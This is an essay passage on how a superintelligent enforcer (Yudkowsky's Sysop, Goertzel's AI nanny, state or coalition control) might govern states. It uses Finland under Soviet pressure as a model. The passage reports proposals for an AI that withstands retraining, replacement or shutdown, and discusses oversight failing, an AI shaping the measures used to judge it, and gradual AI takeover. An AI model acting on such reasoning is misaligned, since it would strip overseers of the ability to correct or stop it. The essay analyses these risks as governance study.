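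The Sysop would block attacks and the abuse of any thinking being, including an artificial one on a home computer. Communities could otherwise live by their own rules, and people who wanted to avoid the new technology could stay on Earth. Yudkowsky wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". Someone might notice the Sysop only if they tried to build a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and found that it would not work. Yudkowsky was thinking about individuals and communities, however, and gave states almost no role.

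Neither governments nor programmers would control the Sysop. A "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky's term for one that reliably cares about people's wishes, would take on the role only if it expected good results. In March 2001, a reader on a mailing list asked what would happen if the Sysop went wrong over the ages, and whether its subjects could remove it by unanimous vote. In his reply, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would give up the role on its own if it no longer served Friendliness, but he did not offer the subjects a vote.

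The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest, temporary enforcer in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and would block any technology that threatened its work. This would give people time to prepare for the Singularity, the point at which AI changes the world in ways humans can't predict. After at most 200 years, the nanny would hand over to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel called the number arbitrary and suggested that people could relaunch the nanny if they were not ready. The abstract of his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

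Goertzel did not say what states would keep. His nanny would also work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which would take it well into the ordinary business of government. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything a large majority of humans would oppose, but that would hardly protect a small country, whose people are a tiny minority of humanity. One party could install the nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments could do it together. In either case the machine would then be in control. Goertzel wrote only "Oops" about what would happen if somebody then found a fatal flaw.

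Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection, which the Alignment Forum's page *Nanny AI* summarises. They argued that building a safe Nanny AI would require solving most of the problems of building a fully Friendly AI. If so, it would not give people much more time, because they would have to do most of the hard work before switching it on.

### One state in control

Much recent writing assumes that a government would be the first to build superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. They expect the leading state then to develop weapons and defences that make its rivals' forces useless, possibly including their nuclear forces. That state could stop every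 other AI programme by threat or attack and make its position permanent.

Some supporters hope to avoid an attack by offering a bargain. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who proposes that the United States approach China and other adversaries once it is clearly going to win. These countries would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The enforcer would forbid rival AI programmes and leave all other matters to each state.

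Nobody could enforce this non-interference promise, because by the time the winner made it, the other states would have no means of punishing a breach. A later government of the winning state could decide that a trade dispute or an election abroad threatened its security. The doctrine also assumes that the winning state can control its superintelligence. If it cannot, the AI system is in control and is not bound by anyone's promise. Amadori and colleagues add that the winner might not remain stable at home.

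### Several states in control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would wait for the winner's offer. A project large enough to win the race would need an enormous data centre, which satellites could see and missiles could hit. China would have reason to attack an American project whether it expected the project to succeed or to get out of control. The paper therefore argues that powerful states already deter one another, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

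Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which states threaten any bid for AI dominance, especially research carried out entirely by AI systems. States would start with spying and escalate through hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Ordinary AI services would continue. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest inspections and shared off-switches, and don't expect the standoff to last for decades. It would restrain states without a superintelligent enforcer, and might delay the creation of one.

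Mutual sabotage protects the states that can carry it out. A country with no serious cyber force or missiles has to hope that a stronger state's interests match its own. Shared off-switches could give such a country a say, depending on how many states must agree to use them. If a few states are enough, they can stop a dangerous project quickly, but they can also cripple a harmless one they envy. If most states must agree, a large bloc can protect its own violations.

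| Design | What it would forbid | Who would control it | How it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Attacks and the abuse of thinking beings | The AI system | The AI decides that the role no longer helps |
| AI nanny | Technologies that threaten its work | The AI system, once one party or several governments install it | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
| Preventive policing and global governance | Mass destruction | States, separately and together | When defences catch up, if they ever do |
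| Dominance with a promise of non-interference | Rival AI programmes | One state, perhaps with allies | No planned end |
| Mutual sabotage | Bids for AI dominance | Several rival states | States learn to verify one another's projects |

Only the nanny comes with a deadline, and people would have no way to make it leave.

### How middle powers could keep leverage

Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to build the first superintelligence but have things its builders need. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a plan for them. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence first, but that the United States could still lose to China and therefore needs its allies' chips, equipment and support. The plan recommends that the allies ask for access to the best AI in return. They could host data centres, invest in the AI companies,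 and build up the factories and skills that AI needs to produce anything. They would also have to be willing to turn to China if the United States refused.

Late in the race, they could demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. The plan also recommends that countries with nuclear weapons keep the ability to retaliate.

If all this failed, the allies would press for a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone crush them. This would fix the main weakness of the non-interference promise, which is that a later American government could break it. But Forethought warns that to bind the United States fully, the AI would have to withstand every attempt to retrain it, replace it, switch it off or bomb its data centres. Americans would then have permanently handed over military and political power.

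The other countries could hardly check the arrangement either. Besides inspecting the AI's training, they would need to judge whether the American government could still defeat the AI if it tried, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Unless weaker countries accept a promise that a government can break, they would have to accept putting the AI system in control. They would also have to ask early, because their leverage shrinks as the leading state pulls ahead.

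### Would a benevolent enforcer still dominate?

Supporters of an enforcer can fairly say that it might interfere less than governments do now. Yudkowsky argued that people evolved a tendency to abuse power, which a designed mind need not share. Goertzel admitted that his proposed AI nanny was "odious" but said the same of government, which people accept because the alternative is worse.

The main objection applies even if the enforcer behaves well. On Philip Pettit's account of domination, an enforcer that never interfered with a country would still dominate it if the country could not contest its decisions. A coalition might not dominate its own members, since they share control, but it would dominate outsiders. A single state or an autonomous machine would dominate everyone else.

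*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines the objection in most detail. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines a case about as favourable as possible. A superintelligent system has a narrow task, such as checking compliance with treaties, and at least tries to do it. States keep every power they have not delegated. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and must regularly vote to renew it. Rost then applies six criteria, each of which he first tests on an existing institution.

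| Criterion | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software in a US court | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can someone question it and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
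| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

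Rost traces most of the trouble to political theory's rarely stated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators may not follow all of a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target and replace the governor. These checks work separately, so one can fail while the others hold. With a superintelligent authority, they would all depend on whether its overseers could judge its performance. Suppose each of three checks misses one serious fault in five. All three would miss the same fault once in 125 times if they worked independently, but once in five if they depended on the same judgement.

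The power to switch the system off has a similar problem, because a superintelligent system would have to accept limits that it could overcome. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up absolute power after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he lived among people who could punish him for keeping it. If the off switch failed in practice, an arrangement that began under a coalition's control would have come under the AI's, possibly without anyone noticing.

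States could also lose their remaining powers gradually. Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislatures might hand the system one task after another because it did each better. It might exceed its mandate in an emergency and win approval afterwards. Or it might find that a problem it was allowed to handle had causes outside its mandate. Each step could be sensible, and the first could be fully democratic.

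Rost takes seriously the argument that people could accept an enforcer for its good results, as they accept many authorities they do not fully understand. But they would need some way to judge those results, and a superintelligent system could influence the measures they use. An enforcer of global limits would be especially hard to judge, because a century without a catastrophe could mean that it had prevented several or that there had been none to prevent.

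One could object that any being defined as far beyond human understanding is bound to fail tests designed for human government. Rost answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them. This defends the criteria well, but the verdict on domination still follows almost directly from the definition of the case. More usefully, he separates the problems that engineers or constitution-writers might solve from those that nobody yet knows how to approach. He also allows that several superintelligent systems might check one another, and that the failure on legitimacy might disappear if better tools made the system's reasoning understandable.

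Even if the objection is right, building an enforcer could still be justified, since a dominated world may be better than a destroyed one. Bostrom, quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, treats the strength of his argument as roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable in the way he describes. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability.

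### What present AI systems tell us

Current AI systems are most informative about oversight. Rost reports that researchers can now identify individual features inside commercial models but cannot explain whole decisions. Rost also reports that weaker supervisors can only partly oversee stronger models. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safeguards at the time had limited reliability. Oversight is therefore already difficult with systems that people built and can still switch off.

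This evidence weakens Goertzel's case in particular. He expected designers to write the nanny's goals into it explicitly, and conceded that the job might be much harder if they had only a weak understanding of how the system worked inside. Today's leading models learn their behaviour through training, and their developers have a similarly weak understanding of how they work inside.

Current AI systems also give some reason to doubt that intelligence leads to physical power as quickly as Yudkowsky supposed. In 2001 he thought an AI that could solve protein folding could have nanotechnology almost as soon as a laboratory could make the molecules. AI systems have since learned to predict the folded shapes of most proteins, but this has not led to such nanotechnology. Predicting shapes is only part of what he had in mind, though, and a superintelligence might manage the rest.

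Present AI systems cannot show whether a superintelligence would accept a shutdown order or keep a promise to small countries for 200 years. A system's good behaviour while people can still replace it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could no longer replace it.

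## What the Finnish case predicts for states under such an enforcer

Searches of research papers, news and the wider web found no one who applies the Finnish case to AI. The nearest match, *The New Finlandization* (Horelli, 2025), concerns the United States. It describes how Finns reacted when President Alexander Stubb posed beside Donald Trump at Trump's golf course in Florida. Some admired Stubb's skill in dealing with a superpower's leader, while others said Finland was bowing to a great power again. The comparison below is therefore a new inference from Finland's history and from the small model of a state that chooses how independent to be. Its predictions are untested, and nobody can test them fully until an enforcer exists.

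*Pause at least after unipolarity* (Matolcsi, 2026) sketches one such enforcer. Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI will probably let one country, a coalition or an AI system acquire a worldwide monopoly on force. If that happens, he wants AI development to stop at that point for a long time. Many AI systems, each about as clever as a gifted person but together too strong for any human army, would prevent states from building superintelligence or weapons of mass destruction and stop the major powers from invading one another. They would otherwise respect each country's sovereignty.

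### Seven features compared

| Feature | Finland and the Soviet Union | States under an enforcer | Likely effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of intervening | High | Perhaps close to nothing | More restraint, unless interventions are also mild |
| Ability to detect | Diplomats, informants, newspapers | Possibly near-complete | Less if it watches only weapons, more if it watches opinions |
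| Clarity of aims | Vague | Could be in writing | Less, if states believe the text |
| Rival patron | Western economic help | None | More |
| Record of resistance | Two wars | Only what states bring to the founding bargain | More |
| Chance of decline | Real, though few foresaw it | Possibly none | Longer-lasting |
| Asking where the threshold lies | Through a few Soviet contacts | Open to anyone, if the enforcer answers | Less |

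Finland's army inflicted serious casualties on the Soviet Union, as Aunesluoma stresses, and Soviet leaders had to expect more if they invaded again. Amadori and colleagues describe a dominance doctrine which holds that the leader in AI could disarm any opponent with little or no loss to itself. Matolcsi imagines drones the size of bees that fly in and cut the wires of nuclear weapons. An enforcer with such tools could intervene over matters too small to justify a Soviet invasion. But a drone that cuts a wire does far less harm than an invasion. States might therefore become more careful because intervention is more likely, or less careful because they can survive it.

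Better detection could reduce the pressure on domestic politics. Soviet leaders could not know what Finland would do in a war, so they judged by who governed it and what its newspapers printed. An enforcer that can inspect every laboratory would need such clues less. Matolcsi thinks AI systems could watch everything that happens in a country like Eritrea and make sure nobody there builds terrible weapons, preferably with technology that protects privacy. With such good evidence, the enforcer would have little reason to care who governs Eritrea. It would have more reason if it tried to predict violations years ahead, because party programmes and newspaper editorials would then be evidence again.

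Matolcsi's limits are brief, but they are less clear than they look. In a footnote he adds that people should probably have a right to leave any country, and that the regime might remove a few small dictators if everyone on the UN Security Council agreed. Those may be good ideas, but a government that reads them will wonder what else might follow. Technologies with both peaceful and military uses make the limits harder still to interpret. Patell and Guest (2026) raise this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as states. Even an AI system that refused to design weapons could help with research that leads to them. An enforcer would have the same difficulty drawing its limits, and a country with a vaccine institute would have to guess which biological research was permitted.

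Countries can still choose between two AI powers, but an established enforcer would end that choice. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) urges them to preserve it, warning that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose their politics and culture to decisions made elsewhere. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power attaches itself to one superpower and hopes it wins the race. Even if the patron wins and keeps control of its superintelligence, the smaller country has no recourse when the patron violates its sovereignty.

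Whether rival patrons disappear may depend on how quickly one power rises. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a would-be hegemon succeeds only if its power becomes self-sustaining before other powers notice the danger and combine against it. Napoleon and Hitler moved quickly at first, but when they slowed down, their enemies had time to unite. By this argument, a transition to superintelligence that lasted decades would give other powers time to form a counter-coalition. A smaller state would then be in a position more like Finland's, because the strongest power would still have rivals to worry about.

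Resistance might still help a country when the enforcer is first established. Matolcsi would let countries that give up nuclear weapons keep their sovereignty and perhaps receive a somewhat larger share of resources than similar countries without strong armies. Finland's wartime resistance won it something comparable after 1944. But a country can give up its nuclear weapons only once, and it would then have little left to bargain with.

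The Soviet Union's decline let Finland recover most of what it had given up. Amadori and colleagues describe a winner that might maintain an "unassailable world order", under which a postponed book or treaty could stay postponed forever. Matolcsi also worries about stagnation and suggests setting dates in advance. For example, the next advance in AI might come after 100 years and the first ship to colonise another star system after 200, unless 80 per cent of the population voted against it. Finns had no such date. A date would make restraint easier to bear if states expected the enforcer to keep to it.

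In 1961, Finns had to guess what guarantees would satisfy Moscow. An AI system could answer many questions from governments, opposition parties and newspapers about its limits. This may be the largest practical difference between the two situations, but it matters only if the answers are true and the enforcer abides by them.

### Rerunning the model

In the model, a state that fears a loss L and thinks the intervention threshold could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1 chooses a level of independence x = 1 − L/8, but never less than 0.2. A country that fears for its existence has a high L, such as 20, so it stays at 0.2 however high the real threshold is.

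If the enforcer's response is mild and targeted, such as closing one laboratory and leaving the rest of the country alone, then L = 1 and the state chooses 0.875. If the true threshold is 0.7, the enforcer intervenes, and the state loses 1 but learns that the threshold is below 0.875. It can then try the midpoint of the remaining range each time. It finds 0.54 safe, crosses the threshold again at 0.71, and finds 0.62 and 0.66 safe. After five attempts and two penalties, it knows the threshold to within about 0.04. Its benefit at 0.66 is about 4.4 a year, compared with 1.8 at 0.2, so the added benefit exceeds the two penalties within a year.

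Publishing the threshold makes the search unnecessary. A state that knows the limit is 0.7 goes to 0.7 whether the penalty L is 1 or 20, because crossing the limit would bring at most another 0.45 in benefit. Any certain penalty above 0.45 would keep it there. A penalty of 20 deters nothing more, but it does a lot of damage when states are unsure where the limit is. Rost recalls that the rule of law requires general and public rules that people can know in advance. There is also a practical reason for such rules, because secret limits in the model make states give up things that nobody wanted to forbid.

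A published limit helps only if states believe it. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that the announced 0.7 is genuine, and is otherwise as uncertain as before. With L = 20, a little more independence below 0.7 costs 25(1 − q) in expected loss and brings 10(1 − x) in benefit. The state therefore chooses

x = 1 − 2.5(1 − q),

as long as this lies between 0.2 and 0.7. It has to be 88 per cent sure before it goes all the way to 0.7. If it is less than 68 per cent sure, it ignores the announcement and stays at 0.2. With L = 1, even a state that completely disbelieves the announcement goes to 0.875 and finds out for itself.

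| Feared loss L | What the state believes about the threshold | Chosen independence x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere from 0.2 to 1 | 0.875, followed by a search |
| 20 | Anywhere from 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 80% sure of the published 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 20 | Certain of the published 0.7 | 0.7 |

These results depend on how severe the response is and how uncertain the state is, but hardly at all on how powerful the enforcer is. When the state knows nothing about the threshold, any L of 6.4 or more keeps it at 0.2, so a neighbour three times as dangerous gets no extra deference. A superintelligence could do far more damage than the Soviet army, but a state that already fears losing its independence has little room to defer further. States react to the response they expect, and whoever controls the enforcer can choose a mild one.

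Capability does matter, because a more capable power detects more violations. A power that catches only one violation in fifty has to threaten a penalty of more than 22.5 to hold a state at a known limit of 0.7, because the state discounts the penalty by its chance of escaping detection. A power that catches every violation needs only a little over 0.45. A very capable enforcer could therefore be much gentler than the Soviet Union. But if states believed it could read private messages and might object to them, they would consider even lower thresholds possible. If the range of possible thresholds started at 0, an L of 10 or more would push a state into complete deference.

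The model also assumes that the enforcer can respond after a breach. This would be too late for a weapon that could kill millions, so the enforcer would have to stop the work beforehand. It could bomb the country's data centres, which states would fear greatly, or make the dangerous step fail, like the laser under Yudkowsky's Sysop. If the step just fails, L is close to zero, and a state would have no reason for excess restraint because it could try whatever it liked and find that a few things were impossible.

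### Predictions and what would count against them

If states expect a severe response from an enforcer, interventions should be as rare as they were in Finland, and governments should quietly drop plans that the limits would have allowed. Frequent interventions over decades would count against this prediction, as would rare interventions if governments still carried out all their permitted plans. To distinguish quiet influence from indifference, researchers would need a record from before the enforcer existed. Governments could list the research programmes and laws they intend to pursue, and historians could later see which were dropped without anyone having objected.

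If the enforcer responds to attitudes, or people believe it does, restraint should spread from security policy into speech and party politics. Holmila and Ahonen call the Soviet Union a "linguistic regime", in which words and surface symbols often mattered as much as deeds. Finns who said the right things could also benefit. If the enforcer clearly responds only to deeds, public life should be freer, closer to Austria's.

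This prediction fails if people think the enforcer watches opinions but still criticise it as freely as they criticise their own governments. It also fails if parties that campaign against the limits enter coalitions as easily as other parties of their size. If people censored themselves even though everyone knew the enforcer ignored speech, the outcome would resemble Finland's, but the explanation drawn from Finland would be wrong.

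Countries that depend on American AI already provide a weak early test. In June 2026 a US government order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most capable models. *The Kill Switch* quotes a European Commission spokesperson, who said the case further underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty", and a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who wanted Europe to reserve its data and market primarily for European technology. Finnish officials rarely spoke about Soviet pressure so openly. But Europe still has other options, and losing access to a product is a much smaller threat than the one Finland faced.

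Some leaders should become hard to replace, as Kekkonen did, if they alone can talk to the enforcer or its controllers and nobody can check what they report. As in Finland, the signs would be elections about who has the enforcer's trust and parties that stay out of government for reasons nobody will state. The prediction would be wrong if leaders had exclusive access for decades and gained nothing from it at home.

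Kekkonen was valuable because answers from Moscow were scarce. An enforcer that gave every citizen the same answer would remove that scarcity, but people might still need interpreters. As Rost notes, people can contest an interference only if they can tell whether it was arbitrary, and most may not understand a superintelligence's reasons. Engineers and lawyers might then explain what the answers mean, and they would have some of Kekkonen's incentives to exaggerate the risk.

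The Finnish case also predicts that states, like Finland in 1958, will leave the enforcer's limits untested if they expect one mistake to bring a severe and lasting response. Evidence that governments often acted close to those limits despite this fear would count against the prediction.

The number of states may matter here. About 190 of them would live under the same limits and could learn from one another, whereas Finland's arrangement with Moscow was nearly unique. If each had a 1 per cent chance of testing a given limit in any year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is about 85 per cent. But each government would prefer to let another take the risk, which could push the 1 per cent much lower. Other states could also learn from a test only if the enforcer treated all states alike. Austria welcomed Hungarian refugees in 1956, but Finns could learn little from that about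 what Moscow would accept from Finland.

Finally, habits of deference are likely to outlast the danger if people have built careers and beliefs on them. After the Soviet collapse, Finland changed its policy within months, but its leaders changed how they spoke about Russia much more slowly. When an enforcer lifts a limit, states are likely to use the new freedom soon where it brings an obvious gain, but to speak about it cautiously for much longer. The prediction is wrong if they begin to speak freely as quickly as they change policy. Researchers could test this while the enforcer is still in power. For example, if a ban on some kind of biological research ended once good vaccines existed, they could track how long universities kept avoiding the subject.

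### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet Union wanted influence and rewarded Finns who helped it, while an enforcer might only want states to stay within its stated limits. Such an enforcer would not care who won an election and could say so publicly, so nobody could play an equivalent of the Moscow card. Much of the damage to Finnish politics came from rivals competing for Soviet favour, and they would have no reason to compete for the favour of an enforcer that gave none. This is the best reason to think that an enforcer might harm domestic politics less than the Soviet Union did.

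Even an enforcer that cares only about its limits has some reason to prefer governments that support them, since they are easier to police than governments that resent them. Soviet interest in Finland was mainly military, if Holsti is right, but it still extended to who sat in Fagerholm's cabinet. An enforcer with excellent detection would have less need to favour friendly governments, but states would keep trying to look friendly until they were convinced of this.

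States under a superintelligence might also be unable to deter it from intervening. In 1948 Stalin had to consider Finnish resistance and Sweden's reaction, which gave Paasikivi some room to bargain. A state without any such protection would depend entirely on what the enforcer wants, and Denmark in 1940 may be a better guide to its position than Finland.

Such helplessness could reduce excess restraint. Deference makes sense only if it lowers the risk, and in 2022 Finns concluded that staying out of NATO no longer did. If the enforcer applies fixed rules to weapons and laboratories, a country gains nothing by also discouraging its newspapers from criticizing the enforcer. The country might therefore still have a lively press, even though it would be completely dominated in Philip Pettit's sense.

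An enforcer could also notice excess restraint and correct it, which Soviet leaders had no reason to do. Rost observes that a superintelligent authority would understand the people it governs far better than they understood it. It could tell a publisher that nobody objects to his book, or a prime minister that a party is free to join the government. That might be enough if the publisher had merely misjudged the risk.

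A private correction would not be enough for people who gain from the restraint. The National Coalition's rivals gained from its exclusion from government in 1979, whether or not Soviet officials would have accepted the party. An enforcer would therefore have to make the correction public so that politicians could not keep it to themselves. To find cases of unnecessary restraint, it would also have to know what people would have said or done without an enforcer, which could require reading their diaries and private messages. People who knew about this surveillance might become more guarded.

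An enforcer that only prevents wars and forbids dangerous weapons, as Matolcsi proposes, would have no authority to tell a country that its press is too timid. If it also had a mandate to protect free discussion, it could correct more excess restraint, but it would then have views on every country's newspapers, and editors would start to wonder what those views were. A reasonable compromise would be for the enforcer to answer questions about its limits whenever anyone asked, and otherwise stay silent.

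### How the answer changes with the controller

If one state controls the enforcer, that state's position would be the closest to the Soviet Union's. It would have interests in trade and foreign elections, and foreign leaders could compete for its favour, as Stubb's critics accused him of doing in Florida. All five predictions should hold most strongly in this case.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise of restraint from such a state would be hard to believe. The first, which they call the "power shift" problem, is that a country's present behaviour shows little about how it would act once nobody could stop it. The second, the "type shift" problem, is that governments change, and so do the people in them. Full deference does not require much doubt. Suppose one possible president would respond mildly (L = 1) and another severely (L = 20). If the weaker state knows nothing more about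 the threshold, it stays at 0.2 as soon as it sees a 28 per cent chance of facing the severe one.

Most of the usual ways to make a promise credible work badly here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Spending money to show good intentions does not help either, because a state that planned to crush its rivals would have even more to gain from appearing harmless. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about escrow, where the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. But the assets would have to be worth more than everything the United States could gain by breaking that promise.

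They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers define how an AI system should behave. Forethought wants middle powers to demand to see the specifications of powerful AI systems that the US government uses. A specification could serve as the published threshold in the model. But developers cannot yet make their systems follow a specification reliably, and a later government could rewrite it.

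Patell and Guest still think reassurance could work under realistic uncertainty, because adversaries only need to become confident enough not to start a preventive war. Preventing Finlandization requires much more, because a government may be quite sure that it will survive and still advise its newspapers to avoid trouble, as Finland's did in the 1970s.

Coalition control should make the limits steadier, because a single election could not change them. In Matolcsi's version, the AI systems might go on enforcing the agreement until all the major powers agreed to end it. Small countries outside the coalition would look for patrons among its members, much as each Finnish party had its own Soviet contacts. If the members disagreed, outsiders would learn more about what the coalition might tolerate. But the outsiders' leaders could also choose which member to quote, so interpreters would probably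 do well under a coalition too.

A controlling AI system could leave states either the most free or the most restrained. It would not face elections and need not have favourites. If it published its limits, answered everyone's questions and responded mildly for a generation, states would have good reason to believe it, and most of the Finnish pattern should disappear. But states could not easily check its goals in advance or be sure that it would pass them on to the systems that replaced it. If its aims were obscure and its responses severe, states would stay at 0.2, with no prospect of a leader like Gorbachev relaxing control.

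States might not know who was in control. Forethought expects that people would hand power to AI systems gradually, with no clear point at which they lost the ability to take it back. A small country would then have to guess whether a president, a council of great powers or an AI system was in control, and its safest course would be to offend none of them.
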